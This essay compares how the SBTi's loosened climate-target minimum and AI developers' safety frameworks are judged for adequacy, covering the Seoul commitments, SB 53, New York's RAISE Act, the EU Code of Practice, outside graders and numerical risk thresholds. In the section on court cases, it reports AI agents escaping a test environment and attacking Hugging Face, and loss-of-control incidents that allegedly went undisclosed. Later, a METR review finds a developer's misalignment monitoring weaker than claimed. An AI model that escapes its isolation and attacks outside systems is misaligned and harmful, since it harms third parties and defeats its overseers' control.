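On 2 September, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*, a report on what happens once the world passes 1.5°C. UNEP had previously called staying below that limit unlikely, and the report was the first time it said doing so was impossible, according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*. UNEP found only one path within the remaining budget, in which CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. The first row of the table above shows this path.

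UNEP now recommends a course it calls "overshoot, peak and decline", in which temperatures pass 1.5°C within a few years, peak and then fall back, ideally by the end of the century. Even an optimistic reading of governments' pledges gives a peak of 1.8°C, according to Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action* (2026). UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, insists that 1.5°C is still the goal but that the world must approach it "from above". Some climate researchers worry about how governments will respond. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises the report for including little about phasing out fossil fuels.

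UNEP's annual emissions gap report followed in October. In its scenario with the lowest possible overshoot, warming peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C in the middle of the century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The SBTi's line compares better with this scenario than one might expect.

| Cut from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' current pledges, if fully implemented | 5–8% | 11–15% |
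| UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario | 18% | 45% |
| Straight line to zero in 2050 | 20% | 40% |

The UNEP figures cover all greenhouse gases from all sources, so the match is approximate. Still, a company that cuts by 20% by 2030 keeps up with the most ambitious scenario that UNEP considers possible, and does far more than governments have promised. It would fall behind in the following cycle, because UNEP's scenario requires a further cut of about 33% from the 2030 level by 2035, while the straight line requires 25%.

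The new minimum is therefore defensible as a contribution to a peak of 1.7–1.8°C, but much harder to defend as a 1.5°C target in the sense companies and investors are used to, which allowed an overshoot of only about a tenth of a degree. The SBTi describes its mission as helping to limit warming to 1.5°C "by the end of the century", which allows a higher peak before then but sets no limit on that peak. If the SBTi specified a peak and who should pay for the removals afterwards, outsiders could again check the targets against a budget.

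### Would a stricter rule have cut more?

A minimum standard cuts emissions only if companies accept it. Erin Williamson of Trio, a consultancy that helps companies set targets, told Trellis that five to ten of its clients had recently walked away from the SBTi because of the steep cuts it required. The SBTi's spokesperson argued instead that the standard was as ambitious as before because companies still had to commit to net zero by 2050.

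Warming depends on total emissions over time, but the spokesperson judged ambition by the end date. The spokesperson's argument also became weaker in June, when the SBTi made net-zero targets optional. The SBTi regards this as continuity, since companies could already set near-term targets alone under separate criteria. Pierre-Victor Morales-Aubry of the Carbon Trust, which advises companies on reaching net zero, told Trellis that the 1.5°C label depends on the assumption that warming would stay within that limit if everyone set and met such targets, "and that might no longer be true."

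The argument about participation is better, but it needs evidence. If companies with targets cut exactly the minimum and companies without them cut nothing, halving the minimum from 42% to 21% reduces emissions further only if it more than doubles the emissions that targets cover. Examples from a handful of one consultancy's clients don't show that this will happen. The SBTi reports that record numbers of companies submitted targets in 2024 and 2025, while the old rule was in force. That doesn't suggest companies were leaving in large numbers, but it doesn't settle the matter, because some of them may have avoided the steepest rates by using an earlier base year.

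If the looser rule turns out to cut more emissions, it would be a good way to recruit companies, but that would not make a 21% target sufficient for 1.5°C.

Hans and Mooldijk similarly fear that the flexibility of version 2.0 will turn the SBTi into a campaign for mobilising companies, when it was supposed to identify the leaders among them. Their comparison of Shein and H&M Group shows that validation can conceal differences between companies' commitments. H&M aims to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain. Shein's commitment to renewable energy covers only its own operations, while 95% of its emissions come from its value chain. Its target would let it emit more than twice as much in 2030 as in 2021.

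A company can have a validated reduction target and still double its emissions if most of the growth came before the base year. That is probably what happened here, and starting every line from the latest year still allows it. Hans and Mooldijk suggest a separate "Gold" validation for companies that do much more than the minimum. This would help investors tell H&M from Shein, but the ordinary validation would still need a clear meaning.

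### How the SBTi chose the weaker method

The SBTi had considered a method that would have accounted for past emissions. Its first draft of version 2.0, in March 2025, offered companies a choice between linear contraction and "budget-conserving contraction", which adjusted a company's target for its past emissions to keep the company within its carbon budget. In the consultation, 47% of respondents preferred linear contraction and 31% the budget method. Companies sent 75% of the 857 survey responses, civil society groups 10% and academics 4%.

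Respondents reasonably objected that the budget method was complicated and needed historical data that many companies lack. The SBTi's analysis also showed that the two methods give similar results when companies use a recent base year, so it considered the more complex one no longer worth keeping. But the results are similar because a recent base year leaves few past emissions to correct for. The SBTi kept the budget idea only as an option in the asset decarbonization plan, which also starts from the company's latest emissions.

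Something similar happened with electricity. The second draft would have required large users to match half of their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour from 2030. More than half of respondents opposed each version of this requirement, and academics were the only group with a net preference for any of them. The final standard requires large users to report their hourly share but sets no minimum. The SBTi cites unsettled evidence, cost and missing data, but Hans and Mooldijk consider the science clear and call the decision a missed opportunity.

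None of this shows bad faith. A voluntary scheme has to persuade companies to join, and Alberto Carrillo Pineda, the SBTi's chief technical officer, told S&P Global (2026) that the standard is meant to balance what is practical with what reduces emissions. But even a benchmark that companies did not write can drift towards what they will accept, particularly when most of those consulted about it are companies.

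The SBTi can revise its formulas, deadlines and base years, but it can't change how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes. Anyone who knows the remaining budget can multiply 42 by 25, divide by two and see that the new minimum is no longer consistent with 1.5°C. If the SBTi's own criteria had been the only test, a company that met the 2026 minimum would have looked as well aligned as one that met the 2020 minimum.

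## What are AI developers' safety commitments judged against today?

Governments have started to build AI developers' safety frameworks into agreements and laws, and several organisations outside the industry grade them. Most of the legal checks test whether a developer does what its own framework promises. The few checks of whether a framework is adequate depend on somebody's judgement of how much safety is enough. Outsiders have no equivalent of the carbon budget they can use to check the SBTi's minimum.

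### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it chose them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. A threshold could refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed it.

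That last condition makes conformity testable. Adequacy has no equivalent test, because each company picks its own thresholds. A developer that set its limit at a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and one that set it at 1 in 10 would both have kept the promise. Home governments have a say only "as appropriate". Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. The commitments separate adequacy from conformity, but a company could satisfy this clause by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

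Governments at the same summit came closer to setting an outside limit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Outsiders could have compared each company's own thresholds with the shared ones. The laws that California, New York and the EU have since adopted contain no shared thresholds.

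Some companies did not even do what they had promised. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but Homewood and colleagues counted only 12 published frameworks that May, so at least four of the original 16 had missed the deadline. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, was apparently one of them. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists frameworks for only five of eight developers, and Z.ai is not among the five.

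### California's SB 53

California has made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish, and comply with, a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, such as setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft.

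A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

The law requires developers to describe their approach but doesn't require the approach to be any good. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they matter. This probably overstates the problem, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate those risks, and a document without any protocols may not qualify. But the definition would rule out only the emptiest documents. The invented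 policy from the first section, under which staff write a memo before they release a risky model, is a protocol of sorts and might well pass if it were extended to all ten required subjects.

The group's other objections are stronger. If a developer finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce that risk unless its own framework does. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These gaps, together with the penalty for breaking promises, give developers a reason to promise little.

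SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Alaga and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe began at 10,000 deaths. SB 53 does not state how likely such an incident may be before the risk becomes unacceptable, which is like setting a temperature limit without setting acceptable odds of exceeding it. The law also has no method for working out what a company must do to keep the risk acceptable.

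Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before passing the bill, to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Audits would have made it easier to catch developers breaking their frameworks, but would not necessarily have made the frameworks stronger.

### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, did contain an adequacy test. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards" and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban applied whatever the developer's own policy allowed, so a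 developer that fully followed the memo policy could still have broken the law. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

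The new version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but no longer bans unreasonable risk. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act, but it probably can't set a minimum level of safety, because the additional requirements that the Act mentions concern reporting and publication.

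Hochul objected to the bill as a whole, but her objection applies well to the ban on unreasonable risk. With no figure to start from, a judge would have had to rely on expert witnesses or on what other developers did. Companies could fairly have said they didn't know in advance what the law required. New York could have addressed this by specifying how much risk was reasonable. Instead it removed the ban, so its law no longer tests adequacy.

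### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has kept an adequacy test, though a vague one. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks address. A voluntary code describes one way to comply. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer that signs has to decide whether each model's risks are acceptable, in roughly these steps:

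1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and estimates how likely and how severe each one is.
2. For each main risk, it defines measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier.
3. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires and how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. It justifies why using the tiers in this way will keep the risk acceptable.
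5. It adds a safety margin, in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users find ways around the safeguards.
6. It proceeds only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

The developer makes every judgement in this list. The Code requires the tiers and the safety margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify where the tiers should lie or how large the margin should be. Risk estimates can be labels such as "moderate" instead of numbers. Two developers with equally dangerous models could follow all six steps and reach opposite decisions about release.

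Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, or sooner if something has gone seriously wrong. The Code divides this reassessment into "framework adequacy" and "framework adherence", which matches the distinction between adequacy and conformity, but the developer carries out both parts itself.

The main advance over the Seoul commitments is that a regulator sees the reasoning. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption. Before a model goes on the market, the office also receives a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, and states when that justification would no longer hold and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The SBTi's validators see much less of a company's reasoning, but they can reject a target because they have a minimum to compare it with.

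### What the AI Office can do about lax criteria

The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a signatory can't rely on adherence alone as a defence. If the AI Office thinks a developer's criteria are too lax, it can still argue that the developer has failed in its legal duty under the Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

The office's powers to enforce that duty, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission, which includes the office, can ask a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article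 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU therefore has something close to the fifth part of an external adequacy benchmark, a validator that can reject a developer's criteria. It lacks the third part, an outside limit for the validator to apply. To reject the criteria, the office would have to show that they were not "appropriate", and the developer could reply that no one had defined the term.

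Because the Code requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", the office could also ask a developer why it has not matched a competitor's stricter criteria. That would help against a developer that lags behind the rest, but not if the whole industry tolerates too much risk.

The table compares the four laws and agreements, with both versions of New York's.

| | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | What if a developer follows a weak framework? |
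|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The developer | No consequence |
| SB 53, California | The developer | No penalty, unless the document is too empty to count as a framework |
| RAISE Act, first version | A court, by asking whether the risk is unreasonable | Penalties and court orders |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The EU can ask for more safeguards or a recall, and fine developers that refuse |

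### Judging safeguards in court

Courts can also judge a developer's safeguards under general law, without relying on its framework. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which is a question of conformity. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards necessary to protect the public. This second allegation is about adequacy, and would stand even if OpenAI had followed all its policies.

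California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was tightening isolation and monitoring.

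If the state wins, the court will have found that one company's safeguards were insufficient in one set of circumstances. Other developers would learn something from that, but not how much stronger the safeguards needed to be. A lawsuit like this also can't be brought until after an incident, and for the most severe risks, such as an engineered pandemic, a judgement by then would be of little use.

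### Grades from outside the industry

Several organisations assess developers without waiting for an incident. The best-known assessment is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts gives developers letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI systems that surpass humans.

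The panel can find that a company's practices fall short even if the company has kept all its promises, so the index does assess adequacy. But the grades depend on the experts' judgement. The institute's evidence tables compare each developer's framework with the relevant parts of the EU Code. One row covers the thresholds for acceptable risk, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) makes the same comparison for decisions on whether to proceed with a model. The tables show the experts whether a developer has set a threshold, but the Code doesn't specify the right level, so the experts have to decide whether the threshold is strict enough.

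SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses a more detailed method. In 2025 its researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

That second calculation separates whether a framework is better than its peers from whether it is good enough, two questions that comparison with peers tends to merge. The best framework in the industry scores 35%. A framework at 52% would be better than any that exists, but both scores fall well short of what the researchers consider good risk management. This supports Alaga and colleagues' suspicion that current best practice may be inadequate across the whole industry.

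Still, a score of 52% doesn't measure risk. Nobody knows whether a company that raised its score from 35% to 52% would halve the chance of a catastrophe or barely change it. The researchers chose the criteria and their weights, and different choices would produce different scores, whereas a given cut in CO2 avoids the same amount of warming no matter who calculates it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

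An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's claim that risk is acceptable. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim in October 2026.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it withheld from the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring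 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR examined adequacy much more closely than any of the legal checks requires. It asked whether the evidence supported the claim, rather than whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. It also assessed the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR concluded that the risk was low, but largely for reasons other than the ones that ought to reassure people. An auditor who recorded only the conclusion would have missed that difference.

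But METR had no agreed definition of "low". Two reviewers could agree on the chance that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe but disagree on whether it was low enough to continue. The SBTi's critics were better placed to dispute its formulas, because both sides accepted that there was a carbon budget to compare the results with.

### Is expert judgement enough for now?

Many AI safety frameworks are arguably so weak that experts can reject them without a precise limit on risk, just as the Australian power companies' targets failed against every carbon budget Rose and colleagues used. If the best framework scores 35%, experts can recommend many improvements before they need to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

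People using judgement can also consider evidence that a formula would miss. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing confidential examples, and a single number probably could not have captured what they revealed. A limit that governments set today might also be wrong and difficult to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants minimum standards, worries that Congress could write a standard into law that cannot keep up with the technology. The SBTi had to abandon its 2030 deadline even though the relationship between CO2 and warming had stayed the same. AI models, and the best ways of testing them, change within months.

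The case against adequacy tests that depend on judgement rests partly on what happened in New York. Legislators wrote such a test into a bill, the governor objected that the bill was too vague, and the test was dropped. Developers can make the same complaint about the EU Code if the AI Office tries to reject their criteria. A regulator needs to be able to explain why one framework passes and another fails, and its experts' doubts alone are a weak basis for recalling a product worth billions of dollars. Panels and reviewers outside government don't face this difficulty, but they have no power to recall a product.

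Expert standards can also drift without anyone noticing. If a panel gives a company a C+ one year and a B two years later, the company's framework may have improved, or the panel may have become used to a level of risk that would once have alarmed it. The SBTi's minimum also fell, but outsiders could calculate by how much and what temperature the new minimum implied, which they can't do for a letter grade.

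Judgement is therefore better at showing that a framework is inadequate than at showing that it is adequate. This may be tolerable for now, because METR could base its favourable verdict largely on what Anthropic's models were unable to do. That reason weakens as models become more capable. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, a reviewer who wants to call the risk low will have to show that the safeguards are strong enough, and will need a standard for what counts as strong enough.

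## Could a stated limit on tolerable risk be the benchmark for AI?

The most direct standard would be a maximum acceptable probability for a harm of a given size. With such a limit, the EU's AI Office could tell a developer that its risk was too high, instead of arguing about what counts as "appropriate". Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping have used limits like this for decades, but they also have ways to estimate the risk they are limiting. Estimates of AI risk are still so uncertain that a numerical limit would settle only the clearest cases.

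### Absolute and marginal limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. It can have an absolute or a marginal form:

> Absolute: P(harm of at least S within a period) ≤ p
>
> Marginal: P(harm of at least S with the model) − P(harm of at least S without it) ≤ d

An absolute limit might cap the chance of a developer's models causing 10,000 deaths in a year at 1 in 10,000. A marginal limit might require that releasing a model raise the annual chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 1 in 100,000.

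The absolute form suits dangers that only AI creates, such as people losing control of an AI system. For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal form. They would still measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A marginal limit also needs a baseline. Developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each step looks harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose each new model may raise the annual risk by up to 1 in 100,000 compared with the models already available. Ten releases could then raise it by 1 in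 10,000, even though every model met the limit. The SBTi's rule that each new target starts from a company's latest emissions has the same flaw.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. US regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of the dangers of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) for all three together, which is about the sum of the old ones. If an AI developer had to stay below 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of catastrophe, it could run a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 while meeting every limit.

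### Informing decisions without making them

In most industries that use risk thresholds, a company compares its estimate of the risk directly with the limit. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide whether a developer may release a model. They would use the limit mainly at an earlier stage:

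1. A regulator or developer sets a risk threshold.
2. Researchers build risk models, which trace the paths from what an AI model can do to the harm it might cause.
3. They use these to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level of ability becomes a capability threshold, and the developer tests its models against it.

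Developers can test what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the resulting risk. Even in the third step, Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to be one consideration among several. They would also let an estimate above the limit directly trigger some measures short of a ban, such as requiring the developer to notify its board or a regulator.

They see several advantages in a numerical limit. A common unit makes it possible to be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list of required measures.

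However, a limit on tolerable risk gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and it requires someone to make hard judgements about how much to value a life or how cautious to be. In response to the second objection, Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

Since 2024, developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without stating the level of risk they are based on. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because developers no longer connect the safeguards to the likelihood of a particular harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. In its framework, the developer says it will not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm", without defining the term, and promises to bring risk to an "acceptable"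 level. The assessors want it to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. They point out that the company must already have some tolerance, even if it is unwritten.

### How older industries set their limits

Much of the thinking about tolerable risk comes from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk such plants could impose. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

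HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, as long as somebody keeps it under control and reduces it where possible. They accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is. HSE therefore divides risks into three bands. It refuses the highest risks and requires no further precautions against the lowest. For risks in between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

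For someone living near a UK nuclear plant, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. According to HSE, 1 in 10,000 was roughly the average person's annual risk of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. For workers, the usual upper limit is 1 in 1,000. According to the safety consultancy Risktec, HSE chose that limit because it was close to the risk people in the most dangerous jobs already faced.

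In the middle band, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a factory has a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance, preventing 0.01 deaths a year on average. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* valued preventing a death at about £1 million, or more for dangers that people particularly fear, so the valve's benefit is at least £10,000 a year. The factory would probably have to fit the valve if it cost £15,000 a year, but not if it cost £1 million.

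This duty could apply to AI developers too, but somebody would still have to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. For everyday hazards, HSE mostly relies on established good practice instead of such estimates. That helps less with AI if even the industry's best practice is inadequate, as Alaga and colleagues suspect.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals by comparison with other dangers. In 1983 it proposed that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the plant could add about 5 in 10 million. The commission also set a target for the plant itself: the chance of the reactor core melting should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. US regulators still use that figure for core-damage frequency. The two goals are consistent as long as a meltdown has less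 than a 1 in 200 chance of killing any given neighbour, since 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 200 is 5 in 10 million.

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one accident that kills 1,000 people. For large accidents, regulators use F/N curves, which show how often (F) accidents kill at least a given number of people (N). The limit is a downward-sloping line on this graph. In a common version, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer.

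Regulators disagree widely about where to draw the line, as two examples from Koessler and colleagues show.

| What the limit covers | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given member of the public, UK nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Accident with 1,000 deaths, UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
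| Accident with 1,000 deaths, Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

Some of the 100,000-fold gap between the UK and Swiss limits may reflect what each covers, but the gap is so large that there is no single limit to copy from another industry.

AI developers would need a limit on large accidents, because limits on individual risk give absurd results for a technology that can affect everyone. If AI killed one person in a million each year, the level that UK regulators call broadly acceptable, about 8,000 people would die annually. A limit on individual risk would also allow a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, because that adds only about 1 in 8 billion to the average person's risk of death.

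### What made those limits checkable

HSE could set its limits by looking at death statistics. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads, so the risk of a fatal traffic accident was easy to calculate. Maritime regulators took their ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, partly because aviation had good accident data. (They measured the benefit by company revenue, which Koessler and colleagues think would miss much of what AI could offer, such as scientific advances.)

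Nuclear regulators had few meltdowns to count, but a plant contains many pumps, valves and backup generators, and operators can record how often these fail. Engineers combine the failure rates using fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure.

The operating record of the world's power reactors provides a rough test of the target. They have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at a rate of 1 meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, about two cores would have melted. At least five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A long enough record can therefore expose estimates that are too low, though this comparison doesn't show that US plants missed the target, because many of the world's reactors never had to meet it.

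At the Paris summit in February 2025, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met with AI developers, researchers and officials to discuss whether this approach could work for AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, co-hosted the discussion. Its summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists participants' doubts under the heading "Beware the analogy". AI systems are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to foresee all the ways they could cause harm. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

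That objection is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI, but the data are still missing. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, and its pumps behave like the same kinds of pumps used elsewhere. AI developers release new models every few months, and a model has no parts whose failure rates engineers could look up.

### Calculating the risk from AI-assisted cybercrime

SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' frameworks, has made one of the most detailed attempts to calculate AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that if nobody measures the risk, nobody can know how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguards are sufficient. They modelled nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state, using the same basic formula:

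> Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They first estimated the damage if AI gave attackers no real help. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two tests of hacking ability. To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious software. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from its range of estimates and multiplied the values together, which gave a range for the total.

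Most of the inputs describing AI's effect had to come from expert judgement. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

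The best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two. The researchers attribute the apparent reductions partly to the language model's assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower than those in the original data.

The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the gap between their estimates shows how uncertain the totals are. In some cases, the humans expected an increase in damage more than ten times as large as the model did. They nearly agreed on the chance that each step would succeed, differing by less than 6% on average. But the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied together. If three factors are each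 70% lower, the total is 97% lower.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, sometimes for poor reasons. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and helping experts see exactly where they disagree. That seems right, and it gives the models an advantage over a framework whose only commitment is to keep risk "acceptable".

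But the models can't yet show whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because they assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. They also leave out how defenders might respond. The researchers say they could add a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards.

Cybercrime is also a relatively favourable case, because criminals attack companies every day, even if many victims keep quiet. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data for loss of control over AI. The July attack on Hugging Face wouldn't fit any of the nine scenarios, because they all start with human attackers and the AI agents in that attack had escaped from a test.

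### When the estimate can't settle the verdict

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for AI-assisted attacks that kill at least 10,000 people. A developer estimates that two groups a year will try to use its model for such an attack. Each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and, if it does, a 0.5% chance of carrying out the attack. The estimated risk is 2 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which equals the limit.

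Now suppose that each factor could be three times too high or too low, which is modest compared with the differences in SaferAI's study.
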